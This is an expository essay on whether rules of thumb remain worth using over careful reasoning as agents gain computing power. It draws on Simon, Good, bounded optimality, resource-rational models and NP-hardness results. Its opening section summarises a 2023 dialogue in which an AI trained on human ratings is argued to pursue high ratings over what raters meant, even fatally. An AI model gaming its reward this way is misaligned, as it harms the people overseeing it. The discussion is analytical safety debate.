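# Whether simple instincts stay cheaper than correct reasoning for highly capable agents

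## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

Working out the best course of action takes time and computation, and every person, animal and machine has a limited supply of both. People therefore settle most questions with rules of thumb, habits and gut reactions. Since the 1950s, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied when such methods do well. A newer question is whether they would still be worth using for an agent with far more computing power than a human, such as an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system. Some hold that these shortcuts only make up for limited capacity and would disappear as it grew, while others hold that they would remain the better choice for some problems however powerful the agent became.

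Someone selling a house could use either method. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), imagined a seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and he must accept or reject each before he sees the next. His simplest method is to take the first offer above $15,000.

He could instead calculate the best acceptance price. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any sum from $10,000 to $20,000, and each week on the market costs him $200. He should refuse any offer below what he can expect to clear by waiting. The break-even price is $18,000, because the next offer has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by $1,000 on average, so another week brings in an expected $200 and costs the same. A seller who holds out for $18,000 waits five weeks on average, sells for $19,000 and clears $18,000 after costs. A seller who takes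 the first offer above $15,000 waits two weeks on average, sells for $17,500 and clears $17,100. The calculation gains him $900, so he should do it only if it costs him less than that.

The $15,000 rule is a heuristic, or shortcut, which is a procedure that ignores some of the available information or skips some valid inferences to reach an answer with less effort. The seller who follows it doesn't consider how the offers are spread or what waiting costs. Careful reasoning means working out an answer from a model of the situation and a principle, which is a general rule that an agent can use to derive the answer in each particular case. In the house sale, the model consists of the spread of offers and the weekly cost, and the principle is to maximise expected gain. If the weekly cost rose to $800, the same principle would give an acceptance price of $16,000, while the heuristic would still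 give $15,000. An instinct is a heuristic that evolution, training or design has built into an agent and that the agent follows without deliberation. A seller who takes a low bid as an insult and sends the buyer away is acting on instinct.

### The 2023 dialogue

The claim about highly capable agents appears in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth published on 17 November 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum for writing on rationality and AI. The dialogue is mainly about an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, which Tyre wanted to understand. Yudkowsky holds that human judges make systematic errors, and that an AI system that perfectly learned to maximise their ratings would kill them. Wentworth defended a version of this argument, in which a system trained on ratings will come to aim at high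 ratings and neglect whatever the judges meant to reward.

Instincts came up when Tyre objected that if training punished every plan that threatened a person's bodily autonomy, the system would surely acquire at least some direct aversion to such plans. Wentworth replied that an agent can come to act effectively in two ways. It may have hard-coded urges that produce useful behaviour directly, or it may have a model of the world, a concept of what it wants, and a search for plans to achieve it. His rough claim, which he said needed many caveats, was that an agent has general intelligence to about the extent that it relies on modelling and search. He thought humans are a jumble of both. This matters for AI because a trained aversion can restrain a system only if it survives as the system grows more capable. Tyre acknowledged later in the dialogue that a set of narrow heuristics would not cover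 every dangerous plan.

Tyre doubted that generality requires search. GPT-4, an OpenAI model then eight months old, seemed pretty general to him, and he guessed that it was closer to "a pile of overlapping heuristics". He tentatively accepted that any artificial general intelligence worth the name would do some modelling and search. Within a few sentences, he gave three answers about how much heuristic machinery would remain alongside it.

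He first supposed that none would remain in the limit of training, unless the system lacked the computational capacity for explicit modelling and search to beat simpler heuristics. He thought humans lack that capacity in some matters, and gave the example of caring about one's friends, which competes well with constantly calculating personal advantage. He expected less of this in AI systems, which can have a much bigger "cranial capacity".

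He then hesitated, and guessed that "at whatever level of brain size, there will be some problems" that are too inefficient to solve the "proper" way, and for which comparatively simple heuristics or values work better. This is the strongest form of the claim, because it covers agents of any brain size.

Finally, he wondered whether the contrast might disappear. A capable enough agent might have a general process for choosing the right level of approximation for each problem, and would then use as much thought as the situation deserved.

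The three answers disagree mainly about how much an agent's remaining shortcuts would matter. No agent has unlimited capacity, so Tyre's guess amounts to saying that the exception he first allowed, for systems short of capacity, always applies to some degree. An agent that chooses its own level of approximation would also still use shortcuts, because it will choose a crude level for many problems, but it would no longer have two separate kinds of mechanism.

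Even a surprisingly small problem can exceed an agent's computing capacity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* includes an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, in which someone tries to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency by brute force. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to check, which would take an ultra-fast supercomputer 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the figure as a number of pairs of beliefs. That must be a slip, because 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs; the figure matches the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.) Each additional belief doubles the work, so a computer twice as fast could check only one more belief in the same time.

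Before Tyre gave his three answers, Wentworth already saw strong reason to expect instincts to play a smaller part in AI motivation than in human motivation, at least if the decisive gains in capability came during training. He made an exception for any instinct that an AI "reflectively hard-codes into itself as a computational shortcut", which he called conceptually very different from an evolved one. Such an instinct is a compiled shortcut, a heuristic that an agent makes for itself by storing the result of earlier careful reasoning. For example, an estate agent who sells fifty houses a year can do the seller's calculation once and from then on refuse anything under $18,000. This rule takes as little effort to apply as the $15,000 rule, but the estate agent knows where it came from and can redo the sum when the market changes. Someone with an evolved urge has no such record to consult.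 If very capable agents turned out to be full of compiled shortcuts, that would support Tyre's guess about heuristics but would be little evidence for instincts of the evolved kind.

Goals that evolution built into people should also be distinguished from instincts. Tyre's *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* (2024) expands on the dialogue's tangent about the human drive for status. People pursue status through decades-long careers that have no counterpart in the ancestral environment, so the drive may be inborn while the pursuit is deliberate. Tyre later called the post badly written, and one objection to it was that "status" may only be a name for whatever people turned out to seek. Still, a more capable agent could keep an inborn goal and plan better for it, so the survival of built-in goals would not show that shortcuts survive.

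The dialogue offers little support for the claim. Wentworth answered Tyre's whole message with "That all sounds about right", and the two went back to ratings. Neither argued for the guess, so arguments for it have to come from other sources.

### Simon and Good

Much of that case begins with Simon. He criticised the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. It would treat limits on calculation as constraints on a choice, just like an animal's top speed. He soon named the idea "bounded rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of theories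 that depart from perfect rationality.

The house seller is doing what Simon called satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough and then stopping. Simon thought that chess players do something similar when they pick out positions that are clearly won, then look for a move that leads to one whatever the opponent replies. He roughly estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. With this procedure, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions. The footnote reporting this result doesn't measure how good the resulting moves were, so it doesn't show whether the smaller search led to worse moves. Simon was also writing about organisms with their actual limits, and Tyre's guess goes further because it concerns what happens when those limits loosen.

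Simon saw an advantage in his procedure: the chooser need not estimate what more information would cost. The British statistician I. J. Good instead included the cost of thinking in his definition of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as though deliberation were free, while an agent with type II rationality allows for its cost. Suppose a house seller could gain $900 by calculating but would have to pay a statistician $2,000 to do it. He is rational in the type II sense if he keeps his rule of thumb. Good's definition applies to capable agents as well as weak ones, which makes it a closer precursor of Tyre's guess than Simon's procedure. But it does not establish how often the rule of thumb will be the better choice once calculation takes little effort.

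Computer scientists took up these ideas early. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) surveyed a growing literature on how probability, utility and limited resources together influence the design of reasoning systems.

### Cost, net value and accuracy

Tyre guesses that the "proper" way is too inefficient and that simpler heuristics work better. The first can be true for an agent even if the second is false, and "better" is ambiguous, which leaves three claims to separate.

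The cost claim is that at every level of computational capacity, some problems take less computation to handle by heuristic than by careful reasoning. (Computational capacity is the number of elementary operations an agent can perform per unit of time, together with its memory.) In the house sale, comparing an offer with $15,000 takes one operation and deriving the figure of $18,000 takes many, whether the seller has a notepad or a data centre. Yet a computer can derive it for a tiny fraction of a cent, and the seller still gains the $900 by using it. For a seller with a computer and good data on offers, the rule of thumb always takes less computation, but it is the wrong method. The cost claim is close to trivially true, and evidence for it gives an agent very little help in choosing a method, because a coin toss would also take little computation.

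The stronger, net-value claim is that at every level of capacity, an agent does better to handle some problems by heuristic, once the effort of thinking is counted. The decision theorist Leonard Savage gave an example in a 1967 draft, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires him to compute the digit, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize. If the prize is $10, a guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right and so is worth $1, while computing the digit brings in $10 minus the cost of the computation. Guessing is therefore better whenever the computation costs more than $9. Since the guess is still wrong nine times in ten, its higher net value doesn't support the idea that shortcuts are more accurate.

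Savage's example also shows what "at every level" means. A faster computer can calculate the digit within the $9 budget, so guessing is no longer the better choice for that digit, but it is still better for some more remote digit. The net-value claim requires only that the shortcut is better for some problem at each level of capacity, and the problem can differ from level to level. The digits of π come close to proving this version of the claim on their own. It is much harder to tell whether the problems agents care about behave the same way. More fundamentally, Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, though he could not demonstrate it.

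The accuracy claim is that heuristics answer some problems more accurately even if thinking takes no effort. Suppose a baker sells 100, 104, 97, 103, 99 and 101 loaves in six successive weeks and wants a forecast for the seventh. A fifth-degree polynomial that passes exactly through all six figures predicts 250 loaves. The plain average, which ignores the order of the weeks, predicts 101. The average is the better forecast because the curve has fitted every chance variation in sales. Computation doesn't explain the difference, since a laptop produces either number at once. More computing power would not improve the curve's forecast, though a simpler model or more data might. A result like this is no evidence for the cost claim, but it does bear on net value, since a method that is more accurate and needs no more computation leaves the baker better off.

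Defenders of careful reasoning can fairly object that the curve was a bad model. A careful forecaster would have expected chance variation and also arrived near the average. Many of them would add a general argument from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent represents its uncertainty by probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the lore that a rational decision-maker never turns down free information, because it can only help, and that the purported exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. The rule is sometimes called Good's Principle, after the same I. J. Good. If it is right, then whenever a heuristic appears to beat careful reasoning on accuracy, either the reasoning used a poor model or there is a cost that nobody has counted. Cases with an uncounted cost belong under net value.

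## When does careful reasoning repay its cost, and does faster computing change the answer?

Taking a shortcut is better than reasoning carefully when the extra accuracy is worth less than the extra time and computation. A faster agent finishes the same reasoning sooner, but its time may also be worth more. To see which effect is larger, it helps to start with what good reasoning could mean for a machine that can't compute everything.

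### Rationality for a machine with limits

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian compared four standards of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. No real machine does this outside trivial environments, because the world changes while the machine is working out the best action.

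Calculative rationality is easier to reach and less useful. A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been best when it began to think. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move and so lose on the clock.

Under metalevel rationality, an agent accounts for the time it spends computing and picks the best combination of computations and action for each decision. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality this way. But picking the right computations also takes computation, and is often harder than solving the original problem.

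Russell and Subramanian's own proposal, bounded optimality, judges whole programs instead of single actions or single deliberations. For a given machine, environment and measure of success, the bounded-optimal program is the one that scores highest on average when that machine runs it in that environment. In symbols, it is the program *l* that maximises V(*l*, M, E), where M is the machine, E is the environment and V is the expected score. V already accounts for time spent thinking, since a slow program acts late and scores worse. A finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs, so one of them must score highest, and a machine can always meet the standard in principle. But that program can be hard to find. Eight megabytes of memory have about 67 million bits and can therefore hold any of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and Russell and Subramanian did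 not claim to know which of them plays the best tournament chess.

Under bounded optimality, the best program might be a list of reflexes, a long search or a mixture, depending on the machine and the environment. We can therefore ask whether the best program still contains shortcuts as the machine gets faster.

Russell and Subramanian answered this question exactly for simple cases. They imagined a machine that reads the address on each letter and must send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. The machine has several recognition procedures, each with a known running time and expected quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. Suppose three procedures take two, five and seven seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With six seconds, the machine should use the five-second procedure. On a machine twice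 as fast, the seven-second procedure takes three and a half seconds and becomes the best choice.

If there is no deadline but every second of delay lowers the value of the result by the same amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

Quick procedures are also useful when the deadline is uncertain. The machine can run a fast procedure first and then a slower one, so it has an answer ready if the next letter comes early. In Russell and Subramanian's model of the sorter, the best sequence of procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure on the same hardware when letters arrived at around six a minute. They concluded that a bounded agent should probably have a range of default behaviours, from simple to sophisticated.

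That is a reasonable argument for keeping instincts alongside reasoning, but it weakens as computers get faster. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, it will cut off the seven-second procedure 70% of the time. On a machine a hundred times faster, the procedure takes 0.07 seconds, and the deadline cuts it off less than 1% of the time.

### What a second of thought is worth

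Psychologists later applied bounded optimality to people. According to Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, the best procedure for a person to use is the one, among those the brain can carry out, that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the resources used.

Although the candidates in the formula are all called heuristics, a long calculation can still win. The cost is an opportunity cost, meaning what the agent could have gained by spending the same time and computation elsewhere. It depends on how long the procedure runs, how much of the agent's capacity it uses, and what a unit of that capacity is worth per unit of time. *Learning to maximize reward rate* compares this to buying a coat, where a higher price gets a more stylish coat but leaves less money for everything else.

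Lieder and Griffiths think a person doesn't have to solve the formula because evolution, learning and development have already solved it for most decisions, and that the answer will almost always be a simple rule. But they were writing about brains, whose limits they held fixed, and they noted that a large enough change in those limits might mean redoing the analysis. So we can't assume their expectation holds for an agent a thousand times faster.

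Working out whether careful reasoning is worth the time it takes requires a figure for the value of time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, used an animal's average rate of reward. If a rat has been earning ten food pellets a minute, it loses one pellet by pausing for six seconds. *Performance-gated deliberation* formally defines this rate, for a long series of trials, as total reward divided by total time.

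In the model of Keramati and colleagues, an animal has a fast habit system, which stores an uncertain estimate of what each action is worth, and a slow planning system, which they assume always finds the true value. The animal should plan only when the expected benefit exceeds the reward it would earn on average in the time planning takes. Planning has a benefit only if it might change the choice. Suppose the habit system estimates that one lever is worth 10 and another 8, but the second is really worth either 4 or 12, with equal probability. Half the time, planning would reveal that switching to the second lever gains 2, so planning is worth 1 on average. If planning takes two seconds, an animal that normally earns 0.3 a second should plan, because it gives up only 0.6, but one that normally earns 0.6 a second should not, because it would give up 1.2.

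Some animal behaviour fits this model. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look from one path to the other, but they do so less after long training. After a little training, an animal stops working for a food that experimenters have made unpleasant, but after a lot of training it keeps working. In the model, these changes occur because habit estimates improve with practice, so planning adds less. The findings support the idea of a trade-off better than they support this particular way of valuing time, because they don't involve a change in the value of time.

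### The break-even stake

These pieces give a simple test for when careful reasoning pays. Suppose an agent can use a shortcut or can reason for *n* extra steps. It performs *v* steps per second, so reasoning takes *n*/*v* seconds longer, and if a second is worth *r*, the delay costs *rn*/*v*. Reasoning raises the chance of success by *d*. If success is worth *S* more than failure, the expected gain is *dS*. Reasoning pays when the gain exceeds the cost, which is when

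*S* > *rn*/(*vd*).

This is Russell and Subramanian's rule for a constant cost of delay, applied to two procedures.

An insurance office, for example, might use a computer to decide whether claims are genuine. A quick look at the form is right 90% of the time and a full check is right 95% of the time, so *d* is 0.05. The full check takes 600 million extra steps, or ten minutes on a computer that performs a million steps a second. If the computer could earn one cent a second on other work, the check costs $6, and dividing by 0.05 gives a break-even stake of $120. If a mistake costs the office the amount of the claim, it should fully check claims above $120 and take a quick look at the rest. The break-even stake depends as much on the improvement in accuracy as on the price of the check, so if the check improved accuracy by only half a percentage point, the stake would be $1,200.

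On a computer 1,000 times faster, the check takes 0.6 seconds. If a second is still worth one cent, the break-even stake falls to 12 cents, and practically every claim is worth a full check. But if a second on the new computer is worth $10, the check costs $6 again and the break-even stake returns to $120. Greater speed alone therefore doesn't guarantee a lower break-even stake. The stake depends on *r*/*v*, the value of a single step of computation, which falls only if the agent's speed grows faster than the value of its time.

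The value of time, *r*, could rise in proportion to speed. If the office had an endless queue of equally valuable claims and could handle every part of each claim 1,000 times faster, it would earn 1,000 times as much per second. It's easier to think of reasons why *r* would rise more slowly. The office may run out of claims, or it may have to wait for a doctor's letter that takes as long to arrive as before. An agent that does its most valuable work first would also use any extra capacity for less valuable work. But a much faster agent might discover valuable uses of computation that a slow one could never attempt. Algebra can't settle whether *r* rises as fast as speed, and the answer probably differs between kinds of work.

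The value of time can also change while the machine stays the same. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz described a computer that monitors a patient in intensive care and must estimate the probability of a dangerous condition before deciding on a costly treatment. One method estimates the probability by repeated simulation. A more heuristic method leaves out the less important connections between symptoms and causes, so its estimate improves faster at first and more slowly later. Simulation is the better choice at first, even though the patient is already struggling to breathe. If the patient suddenly shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, delay becomes much more harmful and the heuristic method becomes the better choice. Horvitz drew the curves for this example to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. Still, the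 example shows why an agent's speed has to be compared with the speed of events around it. A fast computer that trades against other fast computers may have no more time to think, relative to the pace of trading, than a slow computer had against slow rivals.

### Would larger stakes restore careful reasoning?

More capable agents may also make bigger decisions. If a second on the new computer is worth $10 but the typical claim has grown from $120 to $120,000, the office should check nearly all claims, because the higher stakes offset the rise in *r*.

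The objection is partly right. The value of time, *r*, depends on the stakes because it is an average of what the agent earns from its decisions. If every prize grew 1,000-fold and nothing else changed, *r* would also grow 1,000-fold, and the agent should think exactly as long as before.

It therefore helps to measure stakes in time instead of money. Dividing both sides of the test by *r* gives *S*/*r* > *n*/(*vd*), where *S*/*r* is how long the agent would take to earn the stake at its usual rate. On the old computer, a full check was worthwhile when the stake exceeded 200 minutes of ordinary earnings. On the new one, the threshold is 12 seconds, whether the agent earns one cent or $10 per second.

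The answer then depends on whether a fast agent faces many decisions worth less than 12 seconds of its earnings. If it makes 1,000 decisions a second, almost all of them will be that small, because the average decision can be worth only about a thousandth of a second's earnings. Such decisions will be rare for an agent that makes one large decision a day.

If an agent makes equally important decisions one after another and gains nothing from wrong ones, whether a full check is worthwhile depends on accuracy and time, not money. A check that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% yields one-eighteenth more correct decisions for the same number made, so it is worth doing if it lengthens the whole cycle of deciding and acting by less than one-eighteenth. Making both thinking and acting 1,000 times faster leaves these proportions unchanged, so the right method stays the same. If only thinking becomes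 faster, the check lengthens the cycle by a smaller fraction, which favors careful reasoning.

Higher stakes favour careful reasoning when they are concentrated in a few decisions. Decisions that matter far more than the agent's average deserve a full check however fast the agent computes, but if the stakes of every decision rise together, the agent has no reason to think longer about routine ones.

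### How much thinking is enough?

So far the agent has had to choose between a shortcut and a full calculation, but many kinds of thinking can stop at any point. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out when they should stop. They modelled thinking as drawing samples, each an imagined way things might be. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine one possible pattern of traffic, note which route would be quicker, and then repeat this with another pattern. More samples lead to a better decision but take more time.

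To see the effect of speed in a simplified version, suppose each sample independently points to the right choice 70% of the time, and the agent goes with the majority. One sample gives 70% accuracy, three give 78% and five give 84%. The agent must draw at least one sample and aims to make as many correct choices as possible per unit of time. A wrong choice has no penalty beyond the time spent on it.

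If a sample takes as long as acting, one sample per choice is best. Each choice then takes two units of time, and the agent makes 0.35 correct choices per unit. With three samples, each choice would take four units, and the agent would make only 0.20 correct choices per unit. One sample is still best if a sample takes a tenth as long as acting, because going from one sample to three makes each choice take 18% longer but makes a correct choice only 12% more likely. If a sample takes a hundredth as long as acting, eleven samples are best.

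| Time per sample, if acting takes 1 | Best number of samples | Accuracy | Correct choices per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 0.35 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 70% | 0.64 |
| 1/100 | 11 | 92% | 0.83 |
| 1/1,000 | 31 | 99% | 0.96 |

The requirement to draw one sample matters only in the top row. Without it, the agent there would do better to toss a coin, which gets half its choices right in half the time. Vul and colleagues reach the same odd conclusion when a sample takes as long as acting and mistakes carry no penalty. Penalizing mistakes makes thinking more worthwhile. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, and a sample takes a tenth as long as acting, the best number of samples rises from one to five.

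From the top row to the bottom, the agent's thinking becomes 1,000 times faster. It draws 31 times as many samples but takes only about a thirtieth as long to draw them. It earns less than three times as much per unit of time because it still has to act at the same speed. In this example, the value of time rises far less than the speed of thought, which makes the agent much more careful.

The agent still stops short of certainty at every speed. If a sample took a millionth of the time needed to act, the agent should stop after about 100 samples and would be wrong roughly once in 90,000 choices. More samples would make it more accurate, but the improvement would be worth less than the time they took. The net-value claim therefore holds here at any finite speed, but only in a rather weak sense, because the shortcut is the same reasoning stopped early, and the loss from stopping approaches zero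 as sampling gets faster.

In the model that Vul and colleagues actually used, extra thinking helps less. Their agent draws its samples from its own uncertain beliefs, so more samples add no information beyond the evidence it already has. If that evidence favours one route with 70% probability, even a perfect reasoner will be right only 70% of the time unless it gets better evidence. One sample gives 58% accuracy. If drawing a sample takes a hundredth as long as acting, the best number of samples is seven, which gives 65%.

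Suppose an agent faces a mix of easy and hard choices between two options, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. On average, drawing one sample per choice is best if fewer than about ten samples would fit into the time it takes to act. If sampling takes no time, the agent should draw infinitely many.

Some evidence suggests that people adjust how much they think in the predicted direction. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They inferred from the pattern of guesses how many samples people seemed to use, and found that the number was higher in studies with more money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). However, they did not observe the samples directly, and the studies differed in other ways too. People also sometimes think more than is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths cite research on simple perceptual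 judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, in which people gathered more evidence than would have maximised their rate of reward.

### Which handicaps can a faster machine make up?

A careful program may do badly because it runs on a slow machine, or because it needs too much computation on any machine. Russell and Subramanian separated these cases with a weaker standard they called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, for all problems above some level of complexity. The factor could be four or a hundred, but it must not grow with the complexity of the problems.

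For example, a good method for sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n* log *n* steps, while a poor one takes about *n*². To keep up, the poor method needs a computer about 100 times faster for 1,000 items, 50,000 times faster for a million, and 33 million times faster for a billion. No fixed speed-up is enough for every list, so the poor method fails the standard. A method that always took 100 times as long as the best one would pass, because a computer 100 times faster would close the gap for a list of any length.

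Russell and Subramanian used the standard to show that a faster machine can make up for not knowing the deadline. Their program runs procedures suited to deadlines of one, two, four and then eight seconds, and keeps the best answer so far. With the three procedures from the mail-sorting example and a machine four times faster, it reaches an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best sequence on the original machine, designed with knowledge of how likely each deadline was, takes two seconds to reach 0.2 and seven seconds to reach 0.5.

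This suggests that when a shortcut beats careful reasoning today, it matters whether the gap in speed grows with the size of the problem. If careful reasoning is slower by a constant factor, a faster machine can bring it up to the shortcut's current level. If the gap grows with the problem, faster machines only postpone the difficulty. Faster machines also don't improve a poor shortcut's answers, since a recognition procedure of quality 0.2 will give answers of quality 0.2 on any machine, only sooner.

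But the standard doesn't decide the net-value claim, because it lets the careful program run on a faster machine than its rival. An agent chooses between methods on one machine, so a faster machine speeds up the shortcut too. Suppose a shortcut takes one second, careful reasoning takes 100 seconds and the deadline is ten seconds away. Only the shortcut meets the deadline. On a machine 1,000 times faster, careful reasoning takes a tenth of a second and meets it too. But if the deadline also shrinks by a factor of 1,000, to a hundredth of a second, only the shortcut meets it.

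Russell and Subramanian also speculated, without proof, that good designs would remain good over a fairly wide range of machine speeds. If they are right, the best program for a fast machine would be much like the best program for a slower one, including its shortcuts. They excluded very small machines, where a slight change in speed can change the best design, and machines powerful enough to compute the classically optimal decision.

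### When would the trade-off disappear?

Careful reasoning is most clearly worthwhile when *r* is zero, meaning that thinking takes nothing away from other uses. Any improvement in accuracy is then worth having, however small. Someone waiting for a train can think about a chess problem until the train comes without giving up much. An agent with many projects has less spare time, because it could use the same minutes to prepare for a later decision. For that agent, *r* would be zero only if it had no other worthwhile use for the computation.

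The trade-off also fades if the agent faces a fixed set of problems and its speed keeps growing while the value of its time does not. Horvitz writes that a reasoning system with enough resources to solve the complete problem returns to ordinary rationality and needs no approximations. The mail sorter would reach that point quickly because it has only three procedures, and on a fast enough machine it should always use the best one.

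Even then, the break-even stake stays above zero. If the insurance computer were a million times faster and its time were still worth one cent a second, the break-even stake would be about 0.01 cents. Shortcuts would disappear completely only if the agent faced no decision smaller than that. If it did face smaller ones, the net-value claim would remain true for those decisions alone, but it would hardly matter, because always taking a quick look at them would lose at most 0.0005 cents each time.

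The claim is stronger if something else rises with computing speed. This could be the value of time, as in the case where a second became worth $10, or the amount of reasoning. If the office used its faster computer to take on fraud cases that needed 1,000 times as many steps for the same gain in accuracy, the break-even stake would again be $120 even with *r* unchanged. An agent can avoid this by declining harder problems, but a capable agent will often want to solve them, and for some the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

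## Which problems stay out of reach however large the computer?

Extra speed helps least when each new item multiplies the work, as it does when someone checks beliefs for consistency by brute force. The supercomputer in Cherniak's example would have to check about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations a second to finish in 20 billion years. At that rate it could check 80 beliefs in a second, or 105 in a year. Each added belief doubles the work, so ten more multiply it by 1,024. A computer 1,000 times faster could therefore check only about ten more beliefs in the same time, and one a million times faster about 20 more.

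A cruder test looks only for pairs of beliefs that contradict each other. A computer 1,000 times faster could run it on about 4,400 beliefs in the time the old one needed for 140. The test is a heuristic because it misses contradictions that arise only among three or more beliefs. For example, it would miss the contradiction in believing that the bakery opens every weekday, that today is Tuesday and that the bakery is closed today, because any two of these could be true together.

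A problem with a huge number of possible combinations isn't necessarily hard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher John Pollock about planning a week. If the week involves 300 decisions with two options each, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. But if no decision affects any other, the planner can settle them one at a time with only 600 evaluations. The week becomes hard to plan when decisions interact, for example when going to the grocery shop first would mean reaching the bank after it closes.

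A clever method can also replace a long search. Trying every possible divisor to see whether two 400-digit numbers share a factor would take longer than anyone could wait, but Euclid's algorithm needs at most 2,000 divisions. So checking beliefs might take 20 billion years only if it is done by brute force.

### Why a fast method is unlikely

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that Euclid's method runs in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for checking consistency in general.

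The consistency check belongs to NP, a class of problems for which a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution even if it can't quickly find one. If a described situation is said to make all 140 beliefs true, a computer can easily check them one by one. Cook showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that a computer can translate any problem in NP into a question about whether a logical formula holds in every case. Consistency is a question of this kind, because beliefs are inconsistent exactly when the formula "at least one of these is false" holds in every case.

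A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Many problems in scheduling, logistics and circuit design are NP-hard, and people have spent a great deal of effort on them. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is called P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The hardness results below all depend on this conjecture or a related one.

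Careful reasoning about uncertain matters faces the same barrier. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus tables giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. A doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and ask for the probability of a disease. G. F. Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard, because a network can encode a consistency check (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

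The encoding can set each basic fact to true or false by a fair coin flip, then add variables that compute, step by step, whether all the beliefs hold. The probability that they all hold is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, although with 140 basic facts it may be as low as one in 1.4 × 10⁴². Anyone who could quickly calculate that probability could therefore quickly determine whether the beliefs are consistent.

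Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate answers are also NP-hard to guarantee, whether they must fall within a fixed margin of the true probability or within a fixed ratio of it. The result covers only margins smaller than 0.5, because an answer of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of the true probability. Random methods that may occasionally fail can't give these guarantees efficiently either, unless another widely held conjecture is false. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that guaranteeing a fixed ratio is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical problem, which theorists believe is much harder than finding out whether one exists.

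To estimate how likely a disease is given an unusual set of symptoms, a computer could simply simulate patients and discard those without the symptoms. If only one simulated patient in a trillion has them, the computer wastes nearly all its work.

### Acting well on evidence that is hard to interpret

An agent doesn't always need accurate probabilities to act well. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug whether the probability of infection was 60% or 90% doesn't need to work out which it is. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, therefore studied the choice of action directly.

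Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a drug after seeing a test result. She has a description of how the trial design, the patients' outcomes and the laboratory procedures produce the result, and from it she must work out how likely each result is for a safe drug and for a dangerous one. Liu keeps the possible actions, states of the world and payoffs fixed, so that all the difficulty comes from interpreting the evidence.

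Liu proves that no tractable method picks the best action for every process and every result, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. This holds even if the test has only two possible results. Liu constructs a process in which one result favours approval if more than half the possible inputs to a logical circuit make it output "true", and favours rejection otherwise. A regulator who always chose correctly would solve a problem at least as hard as any in NP.

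Aiming a little lower doesn't help much. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| | Drug is safe | Drug is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 10 | 1 |
| Reject | 6 | 8 |

A regulator who rejects every drug without reading the result always gets at least 60% of the best expected payoff. By Liu's theorem, no tractable deterministic method can guarantee 61% for every process and every result. If she approves 31% of drugs at random, the guarantee rises to about 73% on average, but any higher guarantee is again intractable.

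She might accept some bad decisions if she does well on average across all the results she could see. If half of all drugs are safe, she earns 7 on average by rejecting everything and would earn 9 by knowing the truth about each drug. So she can secure seven-ninths of the best achievable payoff without reading anything. Under a stronger assumption that several encryption systems also rely on, Liu shows that no tractable method guarantees more than this for every process.

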